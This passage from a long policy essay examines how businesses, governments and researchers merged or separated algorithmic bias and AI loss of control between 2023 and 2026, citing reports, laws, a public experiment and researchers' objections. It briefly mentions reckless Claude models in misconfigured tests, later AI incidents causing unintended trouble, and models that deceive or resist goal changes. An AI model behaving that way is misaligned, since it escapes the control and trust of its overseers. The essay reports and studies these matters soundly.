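A simpler explanation is that companies disclose risks that could cost them money or get them sued. The five risks that Saeri and colleagues found most often are discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity, which includes Disney's and Apple's concerns about copyright. A company can be sued over most of these or lose money to them. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged the concentration of power in the hands of those who own advanced AI. The experts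 considered this one of the most dangerous risks, but it would mainly harm people outside the companies.

The British figures support the same conclusion. On the London Stock Exchange's main market, 57.8% of the 2025 reports mentioned AI risk and 55.6% mentioned the company's use of AI. On AIM, its lightly regulated market for smaller companies, 30.4% mentioned using AI but only 6.4% mentioned a risk. AIM companies also have fewer people to write reports, so regulation may not fully explain the gap. But it seems unlikely that the gap exists because their managers have read fewer articles about AI.

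Companies also know more about harm from AI than they publish. In EY's anonymous survey, 53% of executives said that biased outputs had harmed their organisations. Jaworski and Sutton searched 9,821 annual reports for AI incidents that had already done harm and, after checking by hand, found them in only four. The samples are different, and executives may count minor errors that would never belong in an annual report, but the gap is too large to attribute to ignorance alone.

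Alphabet acknowledged the risk of misaligned AI in Google's safety framework in 2024, but it was also one of the 50 companies in whose filings for that year Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no sentence about AI pursuing its own goals. Their keyword search may have missed one, but if it didn't, people at Alphabet knew about the risk and the company left it out of the document that investors could sue over. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that fear of liability discourages such admissions, and that companies only have to report what matters to their business or investors.

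Legal liability therefore explains more of the evidence, and this explanation doesn't depend on what executives read. It is weaker for documents that companies publish by choice. Only 41% of the documents that Saeri and colleagues collected were annual reports. The rest included AI principles and governance policies, where companies could have discussed loss of control at less legal risk, but hardly any did. Lawyers presumably check those documents too, and many companies that use AI but don't develop it may consider loss of control someone else's responsibility. Some executives may also believe that their bias controls already cover it, but we can't tell from a company's silence which reason applies.

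## What happened when governments used one category for both?

For a while, governments and the experts they appointed put algorithmic bias and loss of control in one category. Between February 2025 and February 2026, most of them separated the two. In Britain, the European Union and the main international report on AI safety, loss of control stayed where it was, while bias moved to other offices, laws or reports. In the United States, officials removed both terms at the same time. There is little evidence that consultancies caused any of this.

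### Two paragraphs at Bletchley

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. It covers bias and loss of control in consecutive paragraphs. The first lists fairness, bias mitigation, privacy and human oversight among the issues governments need to address. The second covers "particular safety risks" from the most capable models, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The word "alignment" appears nowhere else in the declaration.

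The declaration therefore lists the two risks together but divides the work on them. The countries welcomed efforts in "existing fora" to address fairness and bias, and planned new scientific work and further summits on the risks of the most advanced models.

Bias may be in the declaration because Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United States all had to accept the text, and a text that needs such wide agreement tends to mention a wide range of concerns. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) calls the result a "shared consensus" and the talks "broad and inclusive". But the UK government had already set a broad agenda before the summit, naming misuse, loss of control and "societal harms" as subjects in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Early drafts of the declaration would show whether any country had insisted on the paragraph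 about fairness.

### Bias as a malfunction

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A first version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The full *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 kept these categories and divided malfunctions into unreliability, bias and loss of control.

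The scheme groups algorithmic bias with loss of control as malfunctions because it defines a malfunction as a harm that the user did not intend. A scammer who fakes a voice therefore belongs under malicious use, while a chatbot that stereotypes women and a system that escapes its operators' control both belong under malfunctions. The scheme has no obvious place for an employer who asks for a hiring tool that favours men.

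The 2025 report treats the two risks in separate chapters, with about eight pages on bias and ten on loss of control. It says that AI systems "frequently display" biases, but it describes loss of control in terms of "hypothetical future scenarios", and the experts broadly agreed that the systems of the time could not cause it. The report's key findings list biased outputs among the harms that are already well established, and society losing control of AI among those for which evidence is "gradually emerging".

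The remedies differ too. According to Computer Weekly, the report called existing techniques against bias unreliable and recommended involving people with varied perspectives. That remedy would be poorly suited to stopping a system from copying itself. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique, adds that reliability is related to safety but isn't the same thing. The third item in the group therefore didn't fit perfectly either.

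The *International AI Safety Report 2026* dropped bias and lists only unreliability and loss of control under malfunctions. A footnote acknowledges that the earlier edition also covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. Bengio wrote that the team had narrowed the scope "following extensive consultation" to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. One aim was to complement other work, including that of a new scientific panel at the United Nations. The report cites the Bletchley Declaration in support of this division, although the declaration mentioned both bias and loss of control.

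The experts dropped bias from the 2026 edition but kept scams and non-consensual intimate images, which the 2025 report had also listed as established harms, so the fact that bias was well documented does not by itself explain its omission. They seem to have asked which risks grow with a model's abilities and which ones somebody else was already studying. On the first question, at least, omitting bias was debatable, as the argument over the European rules had already shown.

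### Britain's institute changes its name

The UK AI Safety Institute provided the secretariat for the 2025 report. On 14 February 2025, about two weeks after the report came out, the British government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. The government wrote in its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

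Accounts differ on whether this was a change of policy. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute would "no longer" focus on societal issues such as bias. Both accounts could be roughly right if bias had been a small part of the institute's work.

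Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, that his own department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance. In a parliamentary statement on the same day, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said that the institute's work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". His letter gives no budgets, so it doesn't show whether work on bias lost money or only its connection with the institute.

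The 2025 report had put bias and loss of control under the same heading, but Kyle used it to justify keeping only loss of control. He cited the report, which has a foreword he co-signed, when he told Onwurah that risks might come not only from people who misuse AI but "from the models themselves". In *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, the UK government then offered researchers grants of up to £200,000 for work that included the oversight and control of highly capable systems.

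The word "security" doesn't explain this choice very well. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) points out that English speakers tend to use "safety" for preventing harm in general, as in aviation, and "security" when they fear an attack. By that standard, a machine that escapes its makers' control because of a design error is a safety problem, unless the machine is seen as the attacker. In his letter, Kyle relied more on the seriousness of the risks. He wanted the institute to study "the most serious risks", and he thought the public expected it to.

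The American government may also have had some influence. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the American vice president, JD Vance, had said at a summit in Paris that same week that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Neither Britain nor the United States signed the summit's declaration. The timing is consistent with Britain wanting to stay on good terms with the Americans, but Kyle gave other reasons, and we can't tell from the timing alone which reasons mattered.

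Reactions were mostly wary. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The Center for AI Policy, which worried about advanced AI, also thought the narrowing might be dangerous. The AI Now Institute was more concerned about the UK institute's partnership with military scientists, according to its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*.

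### Europe's shrinking list

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", and a code of practice explains how they can comply. There was a strong case for including bias in the code, because the Act mentions harmful bias and discrimination in its discussion of such risks.

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024) puts six systemic risks in one list. Loss of control is third and "large-scale discrimination" is last. The others are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, and the use of AI to automate AI research. The draft also lists dangerous tendencies that a model might have, with bias and "misalignment with human intent and/or values" as separate items, alongside deceptiveness and resistance to having its goals changed. IBM's explainer, by contrast, treats a biased tool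 as a misaligned one.

By the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters had moved discrimination to an optional list.

| Version of the code | Discrimination | Loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First draft, November 2024 | One of six systemic risks | One of six systemic risks |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Optional | Compulsory |
| Final code, July 2025 | Not among the four named risks | Compulsory |

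The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), which campaigns for civil rights online, describes the practical consequences of the move in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). Developers must define an unacceptable level for each compulsory risk. Outside assessors must check the risks that a developer has selected, but they do not have to check whether it left any out. A developer that did not select discrimination would avoid both requirements.

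The drafters made the move because they wanted the compulsory list to contain only risks that come specifically from "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They also thought that other laws, including the rest of the AI Act, data protection law and the EU's rules for online platforms, dealt better with discrimination.

CDT disputed both. It cited research which found that larger models could understand African-American English better and yet be more prejudiced against it. If that holds in general, some bias does grow with a model's abilities. CDT also argued that the most advanced models do more harm because a fault in one can spread to every product that other companies build on it.

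Its objection to the second reason depends on the difference between a model and a finished system. Suppose a company builds a hiring product on a model that a large developer supplies. The AI Act requires the company to manage the risk of discrimination, but only as far as it can reasonably reduce that risk through its own product's design. The company probably can't change the underlying model, and the draft code didn't require the developer to tell it much about the training data. The platform rules that the drafters mentioned would not help much either, because they require risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

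This is a good argument for some duty on model developers. It is a weaker argument for putting discrimination on the same list as loss of control, because legislators could create that duty elsewhere. CDT also appealed to international agreement, calling the draft an outlier because the 2025 safety report had recognised a wider range of risks, such as privacy and environmental damage. That appeal became much weaker eleven months later, when the 2026 edition left out those risks, along with bias.

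The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin writes that the drafters "seesawed" on what counted as a systemic risk. The final code names four risks that developers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Discrimination could be covered again under that requirement, but only if a developer identifies it. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* objected to the same arrangement when the code was still a draft.

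Even after this separation, the European Commission used the broad category in public. One sentence of its press release, which ASIS International quotes, gives "risks to fundamental rights and safety" and loss of control over a model as examples of systemic risk. A reader would not learn that only one of these is named as a risk developers must assess.

### Separate laws in the United States

American legislators have mostly dealt with the two risks in different laws. California's Senate Bill 53 addresses loss of control, as Stix and colleagues point out, and so does the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in Congress. Both set obligations for developers. The Civil Rights Act covers discrimination in hiring whether or not the employer uses software, and Colorado passed a law specifically about algorithmic discrimination in 2024.

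This division exists because different parties need to act on each problem. A rejected applicant has a claim against an employer or the company that supplied its software, while a rule about loss of control has to bind the few companies that build the most advanced models. The division may also make agreement easier. Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, could support a bill about advanced AI without agreeing about discrimination law.

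### Three terms deleted in Washington

Federal officials had used the broader category. Under President Biden, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement standards, set up an AI Safety Institute. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, agreed in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* that it was fair to say the institute focused on the most advanced AI. But the institute also had a consortium that grew to about 280 companies, universities and other organisations. NIST's agreement with members encouraged them to find and correct discriminatory behaviour in models, so the agreement covered both safety and fairness.

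In early March 2025, under President Trump, NIST sent the members a new version. According to *NIST Updates Instructions for AI Research, Removing "AI Safety" Focus*, it no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills expected of them, and instead asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* gives the same account in very similar words, so both probably draw on one original report and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

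The word "bias" stayed in the new agreement, but it now referred to political slant. It had previously referred to models that treat people differently based on characteristics such as gender.

Others also treated the institute as a party to a dispute about speech. On 7 March, Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative Christian legal group, asked NIST for all messages between the institute's staff and consortium members that contained the word "misinformation". The request is not evidence of what the institute had done, but one would not expect a body that mainly tested advanced models to receive it.

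In July Trump signed an order against what he called "woke" AI. It bars federal agencies from contracts with companies whose chatbots display partisan bias, which it defines to include diversity, equity and inclusion (Michigan Public, 2025). The order calls such ideas "an existential threat to reliable AI", and Trump promised that the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality". The wording uses terms from both research communities, but applies "existential" to a danger unrelated to extinction and "fairness" to a policy that most fairness researchers would reject. The White House was also planning to revise the federal guidelines on AI safety.

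### Did one unpopular term harm work under the others?

Using one category for both may have harmed work on one problem when officials objected to the other, though the evidence is weaker than the sequence of events suggests. The best evidence is that NIST removed three terms in one edit. If officials objected only to "AI fairness", then work on advanced AI suffered by association, which is roughly the backlash Paul Christiano had warned about. Work on fairness could equally have suffered because "safety" was unpopular.

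But the administration had reasons to dislike each term separately. Vance complained in Paris that worrying about safety would hold AI back, which has little to do with discrimination. The administration's objections to fairness work also went far beyond AI. For example, the four-fifths guideline it attacked in 2026 covers hiring with or without AI. Officials who held both views would probably have deleted both terms even if nobody had ever grouped the terms together.

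The job cuts at the institute are even weaker evidence. In February 2025 Axios reported that the administration was targeting its staff as part of mass dismissals of probationary employees, who were new in their posts. Most of the institute's staff were probationary because the institute was new, and other agencies lost probationary staff too, whatever they worked on. Fortune observed that gutting the institute would not fit the stated views of Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary responsible for it, who had praised NIST's work on AI at his confirmation hearing.

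The consortium's work was interrupted. FedScoop reported in 2026 that it had been unclear what the group was doing. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July of that year, NIST said it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, some 17 months after the new agreement. Such an interruption affects every subject on the programme. The dispute over terms may have caused it, but so may the staff cuts, the change of government or the new priorities.

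By then "safety" had gone from the names of both bodies. The institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in May 2026 NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium and announced six task groups. One is restarting earlier work on chemical and biological security. Another, meant to help intelligence analysts, has "Bias Effects" in its title, but its stated subjects are misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and attacks on models. None of the six has discrimination or loss of control as its declared subject. NIST says much of the previous work will continue, and some of it could continue in the groups on testing and evaluation. Outsiders may find this hard to check, because members are allowed to describe their participation publicly only in a statement that NIST has written.

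In Britain, Kyle publicly separated bias from the institute's work, and the institute kept funding research on the control of advanced systems. That would be expected if separate labels protect each kind of work from the other's opponents. But Kyle actively supported that research, so it might have survived under the old name too. In Europe, discrimination lost its compulsory place even though the drafters acknowledged how serious it was. Sharing a category evidently didn't protect it, but unpopularity wasn't the stated reason for removing it.

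NIST's internal emails would be the most useful evidence, because they might show whether officials wanted to delete only one of the three terms and removed the other two because they appeared next to it. Alliance Defending Freedom requested messages about misinformation, and someone could make the same kind of request for messages about the March agreement.

### Where the official categories came from

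Consultancies had at least one documented opportunity to influence these texts. Deloitte, IBM and Microsoft were among the industry reviewers of the 2025 and 2026 safety reports. The acknowledgements don't list what the firms recommended, and the independent experts had full discretion over the content. The same firms reviewed one edition that included bias and one that left it out, so their presence can't explain both decisions.

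The World Economic Forum is an unlikely source for the category of malfunctions, because its council's paper on value alignment came out in October 2024, five months after the interim safety report used that category. Earlier lists, such as Bain's or PwC's, came out in time to influence officials, but a similar list is poor evidence of borrowing when many people were discussing the same items. The European code's drafters received nearly 430 submissions before the first draft. Comparing these with the successive drafts would be a fair test of whether consultancies, or anyone else, shaped the code's list.

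The overlap among experts is much better documented. Five of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs of the European code's working groups also had formal roles in the 2025 safety report. Bengio chaired the report and one of the working groups. Daniel Privitera was the report's lead writer and a vice-chair for the code, and Rishi Bommasani, Nuria Oliver and Marietje Schaake also worked on both. Given this overlap, it is unsurprising that both texts first included bias and loss of control and later concentrated on the risks of advanced models. Even so, the two texts used different categories, and some of the same people were involved both when bias was included and when it was left out.

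### How well do legislators understand the terms?

Apollo Research says policymakers have to act on loss of control without a shared understanding of what it means. Apollo knows the field well, but this is its own judgement rather than the result of a survey of legislators, and it made the claim while introducing a report that offered policymakers a definition. The differences in wording between the official texts do support its view.

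A House of Lords Library briefing gave British peers a fairly clear account of loss of control. It says that experts disagree about when, if ever, AI systems might actively undermine human control, and that the consequences would depend on a system's powers and objectives. It gives control over weapons or financial systems as examples of dangerous powers. A peer who read this would be unlikely to mistake a biased hiring tool for a loss of control, but the briefing doesn't show how many peers read it or what they remembered.

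## Why do fairness researchers object?

Many fairness researchers think that talk of machines escaping control hides the companies responsible for those machines, treats discrimination as a technical fault, and takes attention and money away from present harms. They have mostly criticized catastrophic-risk research and politicians who adopted its language. They have written much less about business texts that merge bias with loss of control, so applying their objections to those texts is mostly an inference.

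Open hostility is rare in the research literature. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 1.48% of ethics papers rejected the safety field's framing outright, while 0.34% of safety papers rejected the ethics field's. The best-known objections come from an open letter, a popular book and a few essays.

### The people behind the machine

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about the biases and environmental costs of large language models. Its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected within days.

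Their statement, quoted in Axbom (2023), says that inflated language about automated systems makes people imagine a sentient being behind the text, so they trust the output too much and hold the wrong party responsible. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that they agreed with some of the letter's proposals but rejected the idea that society must adapt to a predetermined future. They described the race to build larger models as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive".

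This objection applies easily to hiring, where "The algorithm rejected her" leaves out everyone who made a decision. A fuller account might be that a firm bought a tool trained on its old résumés, never compared the selection rates of men and women, and let the tool's ranking stand. A court could ask who made each of those three decisions.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a similar point about the word "AI" in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They call it a marketing term for several kinds of automation, including software that screens résumés, sorts photographs, recommends films, transcribes speech or generates text. Grouping these together makes each look cleverer than it is. If a photo-sharpening tool and a fluent chatbot seem to have the same "intelligence", people may more readily let software decide who gets social benefits.

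One case fairness researchers cite is the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit in January 2020. A face recognition system had wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to a video of somebody else stealing. Detectives chose to trust the match, and they acknowledged the mistake only when Williams held the printed image next to his face.

Grunitz's phrase "uncontrolled AI systems" groups things together in much the same way. A manager who reads that a business may be "run by algorithms" could forget that somebody at the business bought them and can switch them off. But most business texts that merge bias with loss of control also tell executives to test, monitor and govern their systems, so their advice assigns responsibility more clearly than their warnings do. The objection therefore applies better to the word "uncontrolled" than to the texts as a whole.

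Catastrophic-risk researchers can reply that they also hold companies responsible. The Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop, which makes sense only if the laboratories have a choice. Bristow and colleagues describe a difference of degree, in which fairness researchers tend to think developers have a great deal of power over the effects of AI, while catastrophic-risk researchers give more weight to competition and geopolitics.

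An accurate description of what a machine did also need not excuse its maker. The Claude incidents involved both reckless models and tests that Anthropic had misconfigured, and anyone who wants to prevent another one needs to know about both. An article on AIhub argues that people rely too heavily on the language of autonomy in moral and legal judgments, but it also states that no individual fully controls what an AI agent does. Courts usually look for a person who failed in a duty, and here they may find many people who each contributed a little.

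Bender and Hanna's account of what AI can do has held up less well than their point about responsibility. They finished the book in late 2024, and a hostile review, *"The AI Con" Con*, says their picture of the technology would have been accurate in 2020. They regarded talk of machines with minds of their own as science fiction. The incidents of 2026 were far from an extinction, but AI systems did cause trouble that nobody had intended. Their argument about accountability doesn't depend on AI being weak, since a company should answer for a powerful system at least as much as for a weak one.

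### Discrimination as a technical fault

Vivek Vaidya, the startup executive who retold the story of Uber's fatal test drive, concluded that people overestimate the quality of their data. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, draw a different lesson from the same crash. The operator in the driver's seat was looking at a phone, and Uber's managers could review operators' behaviour but rarely did. American accident investigators faulted the company's "inadequate safety culture". Better data might have helped the car recognise the pedestrian, but it wouldn't have made the managers supervise their operators.

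Raji and Dobbe took three of the problems in Amodei and colleagues' 2016 research agenda and compared each with real failures. They discuss a fatal 2016 Tesla crash in Florida as well as Uber's. The Tesla driver could override the car at any time, the sort of safeguard that control researchers often aim for, but he had come to rely on the automation and did not react.

Raji and Dobbe also discuss a lawsuit by Netflix subscribers over a contest that made the company's recommendations more accurate but exposed customers' private viewing records. Calling this a "side effect" makes it sound like an oversight, whereas Raji and Dobbe see a conflict between people who control a system and people who don't. They doubt that Netflix would have backed down without the unusually strong protection American law gives video records. They want the people a system affects to help set its safety requirements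 and to have meaningful ways to dissent.

None of these cases is about discrimination, but the argument about Netflix's subscribers extends easily to rejected job applicants. An employer who prefers men, for example, doesn't want an engineer to fix the bias in his hiring tool.

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argue in a *Science* editorial, "AI Safety on Whose Terms?", that technical research alone can't establish what accountability AI companies owe or how society should govern a technology that might transform it. They recommend a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. The research institute Data & Society summarises the editorial in *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024).

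For a hiring tool, the technical question is how to raise the ratio of women's to men's selection rates. The sociotechnical questions include who chose that ratio as the test, who may inspect the results, and what a woman can do if the tool rejects her. The remedies in Jonker and Gomstyn's explainer for IBM may well make a hiring tool fairer, but none of them gives applicants a way to appeal.

Another difficulty is that the reward model in RLHF reduces people's preferences to a single score. Of the 32 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed as confrontational, 12 discuss this kind of reward modelling, a much higher proportion than among papers that ignore the other field. Some question whether contested values can be combined into one target. Bristow and colleagues add that disadvantaged people sometimes learn to expect less. A system trained on their ratings could record those low expectations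 as what they want.

Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, comes closest to objecting to the merger itself. Brian Chen, Data & Society's policy director, was responding to a speech in which Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, said that AI safety should cover threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole. Chen calls this "smart politics" because it gives both camps something. But he worries that activists who accept "AI safety" as the heading for their work will end up enforcing audits and reports, unable to challenge how companies collect data or treat workers.

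He supports this with a historical comparison from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. President Truman's administration promised Black Americans a "right to safety" from "lawless violence", meaning violence by white mobs. In Murakawa's account, that wording made "lawful" violence more legitimate, and reformers turned to modernising the police. The administration meant to promote equality, but the policy helped lead to mass imprisonment.

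The comparison is suggestive, though American policing had many other causes, and Chen was writing about governments. His argument has some force when applied to business. COSO's procedure for biased outcomes is useful, but a company can follow all of it without asking whether it should automate hiring at all.

Fairness researchers are open to the same criticism. Andrus and colleagues point out that both fields gain authority by presenting social problems as ones that technical work can solve, and fairness researchers have produced many methods for adjusting data and models. Fairness researchers have also criticised themselves for this. One paper on Data & Society's reading list identifies five "traps" in technical definitions of fairness, including the assumption that a technological solution always exists. Some catastrophic-risk researchers make this criticism as well. In *Reframing AI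 safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, Casper calls confusing alignment with safety a pervasive mistake, and observes that companies benefit when people regard catastrophe as a technical problem that those companies can solve.

Technical repairs are still useful, though. In the example of the firm with 2,000 applicants, adjusting the tool gave interviews to 40 more women, who probably would not have wanted the adjustment delayed until there was a better theory of corporate power.

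### Attention and money

The complaint that speculation about AI's future distracts from present harms is the most familiar of the three and the easiest to test. The "Stochastic Parrots" authors called it dangerous to be distracted by "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". Bender and Hanna describe a US Senate forum in late 2023 where Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, asked everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call this language a ruse that keeps people too distracted to notice daily harms such as wrongful arrests.

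Fairness researchers also think that people who predict catastrophe and people who predict a golden age help each other, because both make the technology seem enormously important. A 2025 Net.wars review of the book *The AI Con* describes the two as "alternative sides of the same coin".

TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2024 paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces, Gebru and Émile Torres argue that these movements inspired much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence, and they trace the underlying ideals to eugenics. They also object to the goal itself because, according to a summary by Jaiswal (2025), also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they doubt anyone can build a safe system whose uses are undefined. If they are right, a company that promises safe general intelligence is spending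 money on something it can't deliver, when it could be testing products with a definite purpose.

Critics of the paper say it lumps together quite distinct ideas. Bristow and colleagues report this reply, along with the argument that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. That argument seems right about the danger, because the history of an idea can't establish how likely a machine is to escape control. The history may still help explain who received funding.

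The evidence about funding is thin. Fairness researchers say that the catastrophic-risk community has been better at recruiting students and placing people in influential jobs, but researchers in that community sometimes dispute that any imbalance exists. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft had eliminated its entire AI ethics and society team, though it kept an office that set policies for responsible AI. Microsoft was cutting about 10,000 jobs at the time, which is a simpler explanation than a change in its views on extinction risk. The British government's 2025 decision to exclude bias from its AI institute's work is more relevant, but the government did not release figures with it to show whether funding fell.

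This objection applies less easily to merged business texts because they do discuss present harms. Large companies also acknowledge discrimination far more often than misalignment. Listing bias beside the end of the world might still make it look minor, but nobody has tested whether it has that effect on readers.

### The headline experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the general public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third had 4,800 Americans. They recruited all participants through Prolific, a research recruitment service, in samples balanced for sex and political ideology.

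Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. One read five news headlines, with opening sentences, about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

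The frightening headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted *p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
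| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted *p*-values account for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

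Six of the seven changes run against the distraction claim, though only one of those six is clearly distinguishable from zero. The exception comes from the second study, where people who had read about existential threats thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less. That result narrowly misses statistical significance after adjustment, and it did not recur in the larger third study. The third study's published figures imply a margin of error from about −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a small distraction effect but not with one of 0.42 points. However, participants in the second study rated one statement about each type of risk, while those in the third rated all the statements, which may have reminded them of harms they would otherwise have forgotten.

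In every group of the third study, participants considered AI both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to cause them. Hoes and Gilardi also found statistical evidence that the two types of risk were separate constructs. This suggests that ordinary readers don't automatically treat bias and catastrophe as one thing, as merged accounts do.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public stop caring about bias. The University of Zurich quotes Hoes as saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, which is a suitably careful summary. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a reply from the catastrophic-risk side, goes too far in concluding that the common claim about distraction "simply is not true".

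The experiments measured concern, which people don't have to divide between risks. A person can rate both risks nine out of ten, but a foundation with $10 million can't give $9 million to each. The participants were also members of the public who read headlines once, whereas fairness researchers worry more about legislators, funders and executives, who may hear about extinction for years. An analysis of grants, job advertisements and committee hearings before and after 2023 would test the researchers' claim much better.

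Each group saw headlines about only one type of risk, or none, so no group read a text that merged them. Adding groups that read either a merged account or separate accounts would show whether merging the risks changes what people think of bias.

Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation and colleagues (2025), who campaign for the public to demand better governance of AI, argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. They found that people were more concerned by messages about jobs, relationships and mental health. These are present harms but not discrimination, so the finding gives only limited support to fairness researchers' objections.

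### A broader meaning of "safety"

Some fairness researchers do not want to separate algorithmic bias from loss of control. Bristow and colleagues object to reserving the word "safety" for human extinction, because that implies that biased policing is not a safety matter for the people it affects. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights used the word more broadly. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* explains that the Blueprint's principle of safe and effective systems covered discrimination and bias, and connects this to conventional safety science, which tries to keep a technology's risks in normal use within acceptable limits.

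According to Data & Society, an official American advisory committee on AI also recommended that the government treat AI safety as "an expansive field" that includes broader societal concerns. In November 2023, Lazar helped organise a meeting at Stanford between safety researchers and people who work on fairness and accountability. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes its aim as reducing present and future harms.

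Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, gives a practical reason for connecting algorithmic bias with loss of control. She argues in an article that people who can't prevent today's algorithmic discrimination are ill-prepared to control more serious risks from AI.

Chen would presumably answer that a broad heading is worth little if it only produces more paperwork. The disagreement is partly about tactics. Including discrimination under "safety" may bring money and official attention to the problem, or it may leave fairness researchers arguing on somebody else's terms. But even the broad meaning of "safety" gives little support to an article like Grunitz's. Under that meaning, discrimination counts as a danger to people, and a tool can discriminate while the company has complete control of it.

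## Why do catastrophic-risk researchers object?

Catastrophic-risk researchers worry that people who find chatbots too cautious will turn against all work on keeping AI under control. They also worry that a good result on one kind of test will reassure people about a danger the test doesn't measure. Like fairness researchers' objections, theirs apply to business texts only by inference, because these researchers have mostly criticised AI developers and one another.

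### Christiano's warning

A few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Paul Christiano (2022) published a short post called *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications*. He put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction, at around 10–20%. He didn't argue for the figure, and when a reader asked about it he recommended some longer essays. His main argument was about public opinion:

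1. Alignment is the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers want.
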